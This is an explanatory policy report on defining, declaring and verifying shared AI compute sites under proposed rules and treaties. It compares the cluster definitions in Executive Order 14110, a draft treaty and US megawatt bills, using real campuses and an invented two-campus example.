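# Declaring and verifying AI compute sites shared by many operators and tenants

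## What is an AI compute site, and who shares control of it?

An AI compute site is a place where large numbers of AI chips run, including the buildings, power supply and cooling they depend on. AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An agreement or law that limits large-scale AI development needs a list of the places that hold such chips and a way to check it.

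AI compute sites are hard to list because many do not belong to a single company. The land may have one owner, the building another and the chips a third, while a fourth company rents the chips and trains a model on them. Rival AI companies can have machines on neighbouring plots, and one AI company can rent machines on several campuses. A campus is all the data-centre buildings on one continuous piece of land, whoever runs them. For verification, a site is whatever unit a regime requires someone to declare and allows inspectors to visit. Depending on the rule, it could be a campus, a building, a room or a set of chips.

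### Chips, clusters and operations

The work of an AI chip comes in floating-point operations, or FLOP: additions and multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. For a training run the amount is

operations = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips without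 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead. Epoch AI cautions in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that a chip's real usefulness depends on the job. This crude conversion also leaves out memory and networking, so two countries with equal totals could have rather different abilities.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* rates a data centre in Texas at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, so one H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A group of 18,000 H100-equivalents therefore peaks at about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Running at an assumed 40% of that peak for 30 days, it would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Half as many chips would need 60 days to perform the same total. The number of chips therefore limits how much computation their user can do in a given time, but it does not show what the user has done.

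The chips must also form a cluster, meaning they are networked so that they can work on one task. In a large training run, the model and data are split across the chips, which keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow connection between two halls can leave chips in both waiting. Draft laws and agreements differ on how closely two groups of chips must be connected to count as one cluster.

### Why verification starts with chips and places

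In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists set out the case for checking computing power rather than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to count. Advanced AI needs computing power, which at large scale takes up buildings that outsiders can detect. Chips are physical objects that their holders can withhold from others, and verifiers can measure what the chips are capable of. The supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The scientists also point out that a developer can evade checks based on chip locations or hardware shipments by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A useful list of compute sites therefore has to connect the sites with the companies that rent them.

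In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out what a verifier would have to confirm: that a state's declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. They consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users are not covered. Undeclared use could occur in a known data centre where some chips do unreported work, in an unlisted data centre, or across a large, scattered collection of chips.

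A declaration is a formal statement to a verifier of what somebody holds, where, and for what use. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it covers everything its author had to declare. Baker and colleagues' search for undeclared use is mostly a test of completeness, and shared sites make that test harder even when nobody lies. For example, a landlord might declare a building and leave the tenant to declare the chips, while the tenant believes the landlord has already declared them, so the chips go undeclared. Conversely, if the owner and the renter of a cluster both correctly declare it, a verifier who adds up the two declarations counts every chip twice.

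### The layers of control

The land and the building shell are the bottom layer of a data centre. Their holder may be a landowner, a developer with a ground lease (a long lease of land on which the lessee builds), or a joint venture with investors. The holder knows the floor plan, the names on the leases, and how much power is committed under each lease. It can add buildings, sell the property, or decline to renew a lease. It often has no reason to know which chips are inside.

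The power and cooling systems may belong to a utility, the landowner or the developer. Whoever reads the meters knows how much electricity each building draws and when, and can estimate from that how many chips are running. Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Owners* that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, the cluster and the building add overhead. Baker and colleagues propose power meters as one way to check whether the declared computing matches what the site could have done. Meters do not show what the chips are computing, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Whoever controls the power can also switch off the whole building.

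The chips may belong to a cloud company, to the AI company that uses them, or to an investment vehicle set up to buy them. The owner has purchase records listing models and quantities, and can sell or move the chips. The operator, which runs the chips from day to day, knows which rack each one is in and how the network connects them. It can also change the network to combine two clusters into one without adding chips. The owner and operator may be different companies. Oracle (2026) reported in June that in most of the large AI contracts behind its recent growth, the customer had either prepaid for the GPUs or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. Prepaid and customer-supplied hardware together came to $75 billion.

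Cloud software assigns machines to customers and records which customer had which machines and for how long. Whoever runs the software can see these records, and can suspend a customer or reassign its machines to another. This complicates verification, because the allocation between customers can change within minutes without any change visible from outside the building.

The tenant decides what the machines do. It may be an AI company, or another cloud company with tenants of its own. An AI company that rents whole machines knows whether a job is training a new model or answering users' requests, and which data and code the job uses. It can switch its capacity between the two uses at will. It is also the only party sure to know how much it rents elsewhere, but it may know little about the building and nothing about the other tenants.

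End users are the people and firms who send requests to a finished model. They know their own requests and control none of the layers below. OpenAI alone has around a billion end users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A regime that treated each of them as a holder of computing capacity would receive more forms than it could process.

### Four kinds of tenancy

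How much each party knows depends on the contract. In a whole-building lease, the tenant rents a building with power and cooling, usually for many years, and fills it with machines that it owns or arranges for itself. The landlord knows the building's power in megawatts, but the tenant controls nearly everything inside.

In colocation, several tenants share a building. Each rents space and power for its own machines, often in a locked cage, while the operator maintains the hall. The operator knows whose name is on each contract and how much power each cage draws, but may not know which chips a cage holds or whether the tenant has sublet them.

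With bare-metal rental, the provider owns or at least manages the machines, and each customer rents whole machines. The provider can state exactly how many chips each customer has, but it sees little of the workload because the customer controls nearly all the software. In a shared cloud service, the provider controls more of the software and can let many customers share a pool of machines, by the hour if they like. It can see more of the workloads, but the number of chips each customer uses keeps changing, so a declaration would have to report either the number on a specified date or an average.

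Colocation is probably the hardest of these to count, because the hall's operator has had the least reason to ask what is in it. Under US export controls, a host may be liable for restricted GPUs that reach its building through a tenant or sub-tenant, because the controls apply to the chips themselves. Lawyers writing on Mondaq in 2026 observed that operators who only host their tenants' GPU servers may have assumed the controls were of little concern to them. They advised hosts to know which GPUs they house, who owns them, who has access to them and for what purpose. A declaration would contain much the same information, and some operators would have to start collecting it.

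A cloud company can also be both a tenant and a provider at the same site, leasing the building and renting out the machines inside it as bare metal. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its capacity from younger cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers, so the chain of contracts from landowner to AI company can include two cloud companies.

### Two Texas campuses, layer by layer

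The Abilene campus in Texas is the flagship of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, identified the energy company Lancium as the land's owner and master developer. Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation there, was building a second with a capacity of one gigawatt, and leased part of the campus to the data-centre developer Crusoe. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, which represented Crusoe, calls the contract a complex ground lease.

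Crusoe (2025) announced that it would sponsor the buildings jointly with funds managed by the asset manager Blue Owl and with the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure. It said the $15 billion joint venture would cover eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. WTOP News reported in *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) that electricity comes mainly from the regional grid, with a 350-megawatt gas plant on the campus as backup.

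Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI. The campus runs on Oracle's cloud software, according to SoftBank, another Stargate partner. OpenAI wrote in *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* that it had begun early training and inference (running finished models) there. Sources differ on who operates the site. The research firm Sacra, in *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, expected Oracle to lease the data centre from Crusoe, operate it, and rent the computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI calls Oracle the owner of the chips rather than the operator of the facility. Both can be right if Oracle runs the machines and another company runs the building, but if a rule required "the operator" to file, each company could then point to the other.

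Even the number of chips has to be inferred. Norton Rose Fulbright gave a capacity of up to 100,000 GPUs per building when the project was starting, while Crusoe later gave up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, all on one network. Epoch AI estimates about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building, based on permit filings, company remarks, and satellite pictures of cooling equipment and parked cars. On that basis, the campus held 255,000 at the end of 2025 and 764,000 by 10 September 2026, when an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to the customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready for use, and it dates the full 1,019,000 to about 1 November. A declaration that was accurate at the start of 2026 would have covered about a quarter of that full number.

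Crusoe (2026) is developing two more buildings next door for Microsoft, each designed for 336 megawatts of computing equipment, with their own 900-megawatt power plant. The first building should have power in mid-2027. The industry directory Baxtel, in *Lancium*, places the buildings on land that Lancium bought in 2025, so they have the same landowner and developer as the OpenAI buildings but a different customer and on-site power plant. Crusoe describes the project both as a new, dedicated campus and as part of a "full Abilene site" that will reach about 2.1 gigawatts. A declaration could therefore defensibly list either two sites or one site that includes both OpenAI and Microsoft.

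Helios, also in West Texas, is a former bitcoin mine owned by the digital-assets company Galaxy, which leases capacity there to the cloud company CoreWeave. *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (The Block, 2026) reports that Galaxy handed over the first 133 megawatts of critical IT load, the power available to the computing equipment itself, in July 2026 under a 15-year lease. CoreWeave has committed to 526 megawatts over three phases, according to the same report. Galaxy provides the land, buildings and power, and measures what it delivers in megawatts. CoreWeave is responsible for the chips, the cloud software and the choice of customers. Some facilities on the campus are shared, and the law firm Husch Blackwell advised Galaxy on their use and on the campus's energy supply. Galaxy describes its data-centre business as multi-tenant, so other tenants may later join CoreWeave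 there.

Helios is one of many sites CoreWeave uses. In its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave reported 43 data centres and more than 850 megawatts of active power, up from 32 and about 360 megawatts a year earlier. Data Center Dynamics, in *CoreWeave leases another 260MW capacity from Galaxy in Texas*, listed Digital Realty, Switch, Core Scientific and several others among CoreWeave's data centre providers, and Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM among its customers. A verifier who asked only landlords about CoreWeave's chips would have to combine answers from many companies, while CoreWeave could answer from its own records.

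AI companies have also begun to lease land and buildings directly. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI's position there is the same as CoreWeave's at Helios.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. In *Who owns the world's compute?*, Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022.

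The users are a different set of companies. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading AI developers in December 2025 are these:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
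| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own group's |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, some two fifths of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users in the table, own very little of what they use, so they would barely appear in a register of chip owners. Some companies also fit more than one category. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Google is an owner, a landlord to other AI companies and a customer. The ranges are wide because developers seldom publish their chip counts and Epoch AI has to estimate them from power and spending. They are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders must guess how the parent company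 divides its chips between its own laboratory, its other products and, in Google's case, paying customers. Such estimates also become outdated quickly. Oracle (2026), for example, reported in September that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI cloud customers since the end of May.

### An invented example

An invented example lets readers compare different rules on the same numbers. Campus 1 is in State X and holds 33,000 H100-equivalents run by three operators. Campus 2 is 60 km away, across the border in State Y, and holds 8,000. A fast fibre link connects Campus 2 to Operator A's building on Campus 1.

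| Place | Operator | H100-equivalents | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus 1 (State X) | Operator A | 18,000 | Lab L |
| Campus 1 (State X) | Operator B | 5,000 | Lab L |
| Campus 1 (State X) | Operator B | 7,000 | 40 small customers |
| Campus 1 (State X) | Operator C, which runs only the hall | 1,000 | Firm F, from State Z |
| Campus 1 (State X) | Operator C, which runs only the hall | 2,000 | Other colocation tenants |
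| Campus 2 (State Y) | Operator B | 8,000 | Lab L |
| **Total** | | **41,000** | |

Operators A and B own the chips they run. Lab L, an AI company, rents its machines from them as bare metal, and the 40 small customers use Operator B's shared cloud service. The tenants in Operator C's colocation hall own and run their own machines. The whole example is modest by current standards, about a third of one building at Abilene.

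The size of the largest holding depends on how one counts the chips. Campus 1 is the largest campus, with 33,000. Operator B is the largest operator, with 20,000 spread over two states. Lab L is the largest user, with 31,000 from two operators across both campuses. The two ends of the fibre link have 26,000 chips in total, which Lab L could use as one cluster if the link is fast enough for a single training run.

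The parties' knowledge is just as uneven. Operator A knows about its 18,000 chips, and perhaps that a fibre leaves the building, but it cannot see what Lab L rents from Operator B. Operator B knows that Lab L has 13,000 of its chips but cannot tell whether they work together with Operator A's. Operator C can read its power meters but may not know that Firm F has chips there. Only Lab L can report the full 31,000. If all three operators declared the chips in their buildings and Lab L declared the chips it uses, every form could be correct, but a verifier who added them up would count Lab L's chips twice and get 72,000.

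## What counts as one site in AI rules and proposed agreements?

A list of AI compute sites can record places or groups of machines that work together, called clusters. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two in their glossary, which defines an AI data centre as a facility that hosts clusters. One data centre can hold many clusters, and a cluster can run across several data centres if the cables between them are fast enough. A rule that uses either term therefore still has to define where one data centre or cluster ends.

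How a rule defines a site matters most when the rule has a size threshold, because an operator can stay below the threshold if its chips count as several small sites rather than one large one. Rules and proposals use five tests, alone or in combination: physical proximity, network connection, common control, shared power, and joint use for one workload.

### The five tests

Under a proximity test, chips belong to the same site if they share a room, building or campus. Inspectors can check this by walking round, and the answer changes only when somebody builds or moves something. In the invented example, a campus-wide test gives 33,000 H100-equivalents on Campus 1 and 8,000 on Campus 2. It groups Lab L with Operator C's unrelated tenants, and it separates the chips at the two ends of the fibre link, even though they may be working on one model. The test also needs a rule for where a campus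 ends. For example, the developer's own descriptions of Abilene support counting it as either one site or two.

A network test groups chips by the speed of the links between them, which is closer to what matters for training. Under this test, Campus 2 and Operator A's building form a group of 26,000 chips, and the rest of Campus 1 stays outside it unless fast links also run between the operators' buildings. But links are easy to change and hard to see. An operator can lay a cable between two halls and connect it a year later without any change visible from outside. There is also no natural speed at which two clusters become one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts distributed training methods among the main threats to rules based on computing power. Any method that works over slower links makes a fixed speed threshold less useful.

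A test of common control groups the chips that one company owns or runs, wherever they are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in proposing to regulate AI through the companies that supply computing power, and its unit is the legal entity rather than the physical data centre. It includes companies that supply computing only to themselves, so that an AI company could not escape regulation by calling its use internal. Suppliers already keep billing and usage records, so the test takes little extra work to apply. In the example, it combines Operator B's 20,000 H100-equivalents across two states but leaves Lab L's 31,000 split between two sets of records. Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own machines, and nobody adds them up across providers. A company can also divide its chips among subsidiaries, so the test needs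 a rule on corporate groups.

A power test counts the electricity a facility can draw, usually in megawatts. Utilities already have the figure, and a large power supply is hard to hide. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with the data centre's overhead, so Campus 1 would draw about 46 megawatts and Campus 2 about 11. The meter also records everything else in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping other computing out of AI data centres, partly because a power reading for the whole building is of little use when other power-hungry work runs there. Ansari gives climate simulations and financial models as examples, and found no published study of how often a power reading would cause such work to be mistaken for AI training.

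The test of joint use groups chips that work on the same job. It fits the purpose of a training limit best, since the limit applies to the training run. If Lab L trains one model on everything it rents, the group is 31,000 chips. If it trains on Operator A's chips and uses Operator B's to answer users' requests, the training group is 18,000. The group can change overnight, and only Lab L is sure to know. Software can help detect training to some extent. Ansari cites work in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, from signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when training runs across several providers, as in Lab L's case.

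### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Secretary was to set the technical conditions. Until then, a provisional definition covered only clusters that met all three of its requirements for proximity, network connection and size.

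The proximity condition was that the machines be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". In the example, Campus 2 therefore stays separate from Operator A however fast the fibre link is. The order did not define "datacenter", so Campus 1 could be one data centre or three. Two neighbouring buildings with 60,000 H100s each could be below the threshold if counted as two data centres but above it if counted as one.

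The machines also had to be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Servers in a cluster mostly connect through switches instead of directly to one another. "Transitively" means that a chain of links is enough, so if machine 1 has a fast link to machine 2, and machine 2 has one to machine 3, all three are in the cluster. The order did not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applied to each cable or to a machine's total outgoing bandwidth.

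For size, the order set a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". The last three words might exclude a cluster built only to run finished models, although most AI chips can do both jobs. The order did not specify a precision either, and chips are faster with shorter numbers. Nor did it mention sparsity, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications by zero and doubles their advertised speed. "Dense" figures leave this feature out. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold therefore varies by a factor of four:

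| Way of counting | Operations per second per H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 25,300 |

The whole example performs about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at dense 16-bit precision and 8.1 × 10¹⁹ at dense 8-bit precision. Both totals are below the 10²⁰ threshold, so no one has to report. Campus 1 exceeds the threshold only if the count assumes sparsity, the campus is treated as a single data centre, and fast links join enough of its buildings. A company's lawyers could presumably defend the dense 16-bit count, because the order didn't rule it out. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at Abilene has 127,000 H100-equivalents, which would exceed 10²⁰ even on that count.

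The order also used this definition of a cluster in its rules for reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Provisionally, a model counted only if it was trained on such a cluster with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% of peak. A foreign customer who split the run between two data centres, each below the cluster threshold, would have fallen outside the provisional definition. Splitting a run would not have exempted developers from their own reporting duty, which depended only on the number of operations.

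In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the order, requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Baker Botts quotes its cluster test: machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, notes that the networking threshold rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The quoted clause also omits the order's words about a single data centre, so a cluster could extend across two campuses. It specifies that performance is counted without sparsity, but not at what numerical precision. The example still falls below the computing threshold, since all 41,000 H100-equivalents together reach only 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8 bits.

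Ansari records that the order was revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction on which the proposed rule was based. Ansari says the order showed that governments can administer such reports, but that nobody has tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if companies tried to evade them.

### The covered chip cluster and its units

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a halt to the development of artificial superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². States would have to keep every "covered chip cluster", meaning more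 than 16 H100-equivalents that meet certain conditions, in facilities that they declare and open to monitoring.

The draft defines an H100-equivalent differently from Epoch AI, which goes by 8-bit speed. In the draft it is 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, or a Total Processing Performance of 15,840. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a score for comparing chips that work at different precisions:

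TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied.

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, not counting sparsity. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which have half the bit length, so its score is the same. TPP therefore avoids most of the executive order's problem with precision. But a chip whose speed does not double when the bit length halves has a different score at each precision, and the draft does not specify which one to use.

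The number 15,840 has two meanings in the definition. It is the TPP of one H100 and also the combined speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s (16 × 990). The two figures match only because the threshold is 16 chips and the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. The TPP of 16 H100s is 253,440. An official who mistook 15,840 TPP for the cluster threshold would set it at one chip instead of 16, and one who read 253,440 as TFLOP/s would set it at 256.

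Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working back from the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared group of 16 could therefore reach the level at which monitoring starts, but would be too slow for a prohibited run to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals would own that many. The treaty text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the same definition, with a note that the limit is twice the one described in the book as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues treat all their numbers as best guesses and suggest that 8 might eventually replace 16.

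A low threshold makes it harder to check that every site has been declared. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Firm F's 1,000 chips are more than 60 times the threshold, but it is already uncertain whether they could be found, and the operator of the hall that houses them may not know about them.

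### The wording of the covered chip cluster

The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold. Chips make up a networked cluster if they "are physically co-located", have "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" above 25 Gbit/s, or "are networked to perform workloads together". Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the executive order required both proximity and a network connection.

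The opening words are broader than they need to be. Read literally, any 17 H100s in the world are a "set of AI chips", which makes the three conditions redundant. The phrase is plausibly meant to cover chips in storage. The article on declared facilities lets small stockpiles stay outside them if nobody has "aggregated or networked" the chips to the size of a covered cluster, so a warehouse holding that many unplugged chips would presumably count. However, Scher and colleagues describe chip clusters in their notes as sets of interconnected chips, which would exclude unplugged ones.

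The draft does not define "physically co-located". One example is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building", so being in the same building is enough, but the example does not show whether two buildings on one campus also count. Under the draft, states should also avoid "co-locating" AI chips with unrelated computers in declared facilities, which suggests that chips are co-located when they are in the same facility. But "facility" is not among the draft's 20 defined terms, even though states declare facilities and inspectors visit them.

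The condition does not require a common owner, so Operator C's hall is a covered cluster of 3,000 H100-equivalents even though its tenants may share only the building and its cooling. Twenty tenants with one H100 each would also form a covered cluster, although none would be near the threshold alone.

The bandwidth condition is the least well drafted part. It applies to "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", where a host or chassis is roughly one server. A sum grows with the number of machines, so 26 links of 1 Gbit/s would together meet the 25 Gbit/s threshold, though each is slow. Yet Scher and colleagues defend the figure on the grounds that 25 Gbit/s between chassis is faster than internet connections outside data centres, which assumes a limit on each connection. If they meant the speed of each link, the text should specify it.

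The clause on joint work sets no threshold for connection speed or distance, so it would cover chips on two continents that train one model over a slow connection. This closes the gap in the executive order. However, the words "networked to perform" are ambiguous. They might apply to chips that currently work together, chips that somebody connected for that purpose, or any chips that could work together. Under the first and narrowest reading, Lab L could change whether its chips meet the definition by changing its software.

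### Can "or" join the two campuses?

The example becomes one covered cluster of 41,000 H100-equivalents in two steps. Everything on Campus 1 has to count as co-located because it stands on one piece of land, which gives 33,000. Then links have to form a chain, so that the fibre connects Campus 2 with Operator A and, through Operator A, with everybody else on Campus 1. Other interpretations give other clusters:

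| Interpretation | Covered clusters in the example (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Campus counts as co-located, links form a chain | 41,000 |
| Campus counts as co-located, each condition applies separately | 33,000 on Campus 1, and 26,000 across the fibre |
| Only a building counts as co-located, links form a chain | 26,000 across the fibre, 12,000 with Operator B, 3,000 with Operator C |

There is a case for including chains in the definition. Scher and colleagues want a definition that makes it hard to spread training over several groups of chips, each below the threshold, and ignoring chains would leave a way to do that. Networks also operate through chains, which the executive order covers with the word "transitively". The treaty draft, which appeared two years after the order, omits that word.

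The draft's purpose also gives little reason to chain different conditions together. The fast link between Operator A and Campus 2 is a reason to count their 26,000 H100-equivalents together, because the chips could be used to train one model. The other 15,000 on Campus 1 share only land with Operator A, which does not make it easier to train a model with Campus 2. A mixed chain would also have no obvious end. Cloud companies connect their data centres by links far faster than 25 Gbit/s, and many of those data centres have other companies' chips in the same building. The chain could therefore extend until much of the world's AI computing counted as one cluster, and a threshold of 16 would no longer distinguish between clusters.

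Read literally, the condition adds up bandwidth across a set of chips, so any set that includes two well-connected servers passes, even if the rest have no connection to them. The 41,000 could therefore qualify without a chain, and so could Operator A's chips together with an unrelated machine on another continent. Nobody can have intended this, and the condition needs to require that the chips be connected to one another before their bandwidth is added up.

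Applying each condition separately is therefore the sounder interpretation, though the text permits a result of 41,000 without requiring it. The drawback is that the clusters of 33,000 and 26,000 overlap. Both include Operator A's 18,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier who added the two entries would count them twice and get 59,000. Joint use could create a third cluster. If Lab L trains one model on all its rented chips, these form a cluster of 31,000 that overlaps with both of the others.

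Every part of the example is above 16 H100-equivalents, so all of it has to be in declared facilities whichever interpretation applies. The register that states would submit, and update at least every 90 days, also lists the location, type and quantity of the chips and the connections between them. With accurate entries and serial numbers, a verifier could remove the overlaps and regroup the chips under any of the five tests.

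Near a threshold, whether a duty exists depends on the interpretation. Two university departments in different cities with ten H100s each are below the threshold of 16 if counted separately, but above it if a fast research network between them makes them one site. A similar problem arises in a staged timetable that Scher and colleagues mention as an alternative. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come first, within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 would follow in the next 30. Campus 2, with 8,000, would fall in a later stage than Operator A's building if counted separately, but in the same stage if the fibre link made them one site.

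### Megawatts and purpose in American bills

Bills in the US Congress in 2026 have mostly measured data centres in megawatts. Their sponsors are concerned with electricity costs, the environment and local consent rather than with verifying a limit on AI, but the bills are examples of the power test. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction and expansion of AI data centres. Its definition of these includes facilities used for large-scale AI development or with more than 20 megawatts of capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Another Senate bill would require operators to report to a state's government on each data centre they run in that state with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts.

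A third bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it covers any "facility or connected group" above 50 megawatts that houses AI infrastructure. The same article describes the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have state regulators consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed that bill 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

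At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Who is above it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 14,300 | Operator A's building (25 MW) |
| 25 MW | 17,900 | Operator A's building, barely |
| 50 MW | 35,700 | Nobody, unless both campuses form one connected group (57 MW) |
| 100 MW | 71,400 | Nobody |

Even the lowest of these thresholds is nearly 900 times as high as the one for a covered chip cluster, which corresponds to about 22 kilowatts. The 25-megawatt bill applies to each data centre separately, so Operator B's loads of about 17 megawatts on Campus 1 and 11 on Campus 2 are not added together, though they total 28. Whether the 50-megawatt bill applies depends on how "connected group" is read. Operator A and Campus 2 together draw about 36 megawatts, so only the longest chain, which includes all of Campus 1, passes the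 threshold. The type of chip could also change the result. At Abilene, 1.2 gigawatts supply about a million H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts each. With chips that efficient, both campuses together would draw about 49 megawatts, and the bill would not apply.

A threshold can also determine who qualifies for a benefit. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. Such projects can qualify for loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A developer with two 60-megawatt buildings therefore has a reason to present them as one project when it seeks federal support, and as two facilities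 when a reporting duty starts at 100 megawatts. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Communities From Data Center Impacts Discussion Draft*, which sets its threshold at 50 megawatts, would let a federal commission add rules against circumvention, such as splitting a site to avoid the threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) defines an "AI-focused data center" by its purpose. The term covers any facility, campus, structure "or portion thereof", leased or not, that has been specifically designed, configured or materially modified for AI work. A single cage in Operator C's hall could qualify, so Firm F could not escape the definition by arguing that the building as a whole is not AI-focused. But the test depends on what people did to the space and why. If Firm F installed ordinary servers with H100s in a hall that already had enough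 power and cooling, its lawyers could argue that nobody had materially modified anything.

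## How do chemical weapons declarations divide an industrial park with several operators?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens much of the civilian chemical industry to inspection, because ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used to make weapons. Some of these factories stand in large complexes where several businesses share utilities, laboratories and waste treatment, so the treaty's drafters had to decide where one operator's site ends and the next begins. Their rule combines physical proximity and common control, two of the five tests for compute sites.

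States declare their facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. The treaty lists the most sensitive chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have made as weapons and that have little peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. States must also declare factories that make more than a set tonnage of most other carbon-based chemicals, because the same equipment might be able to make toxic ones.

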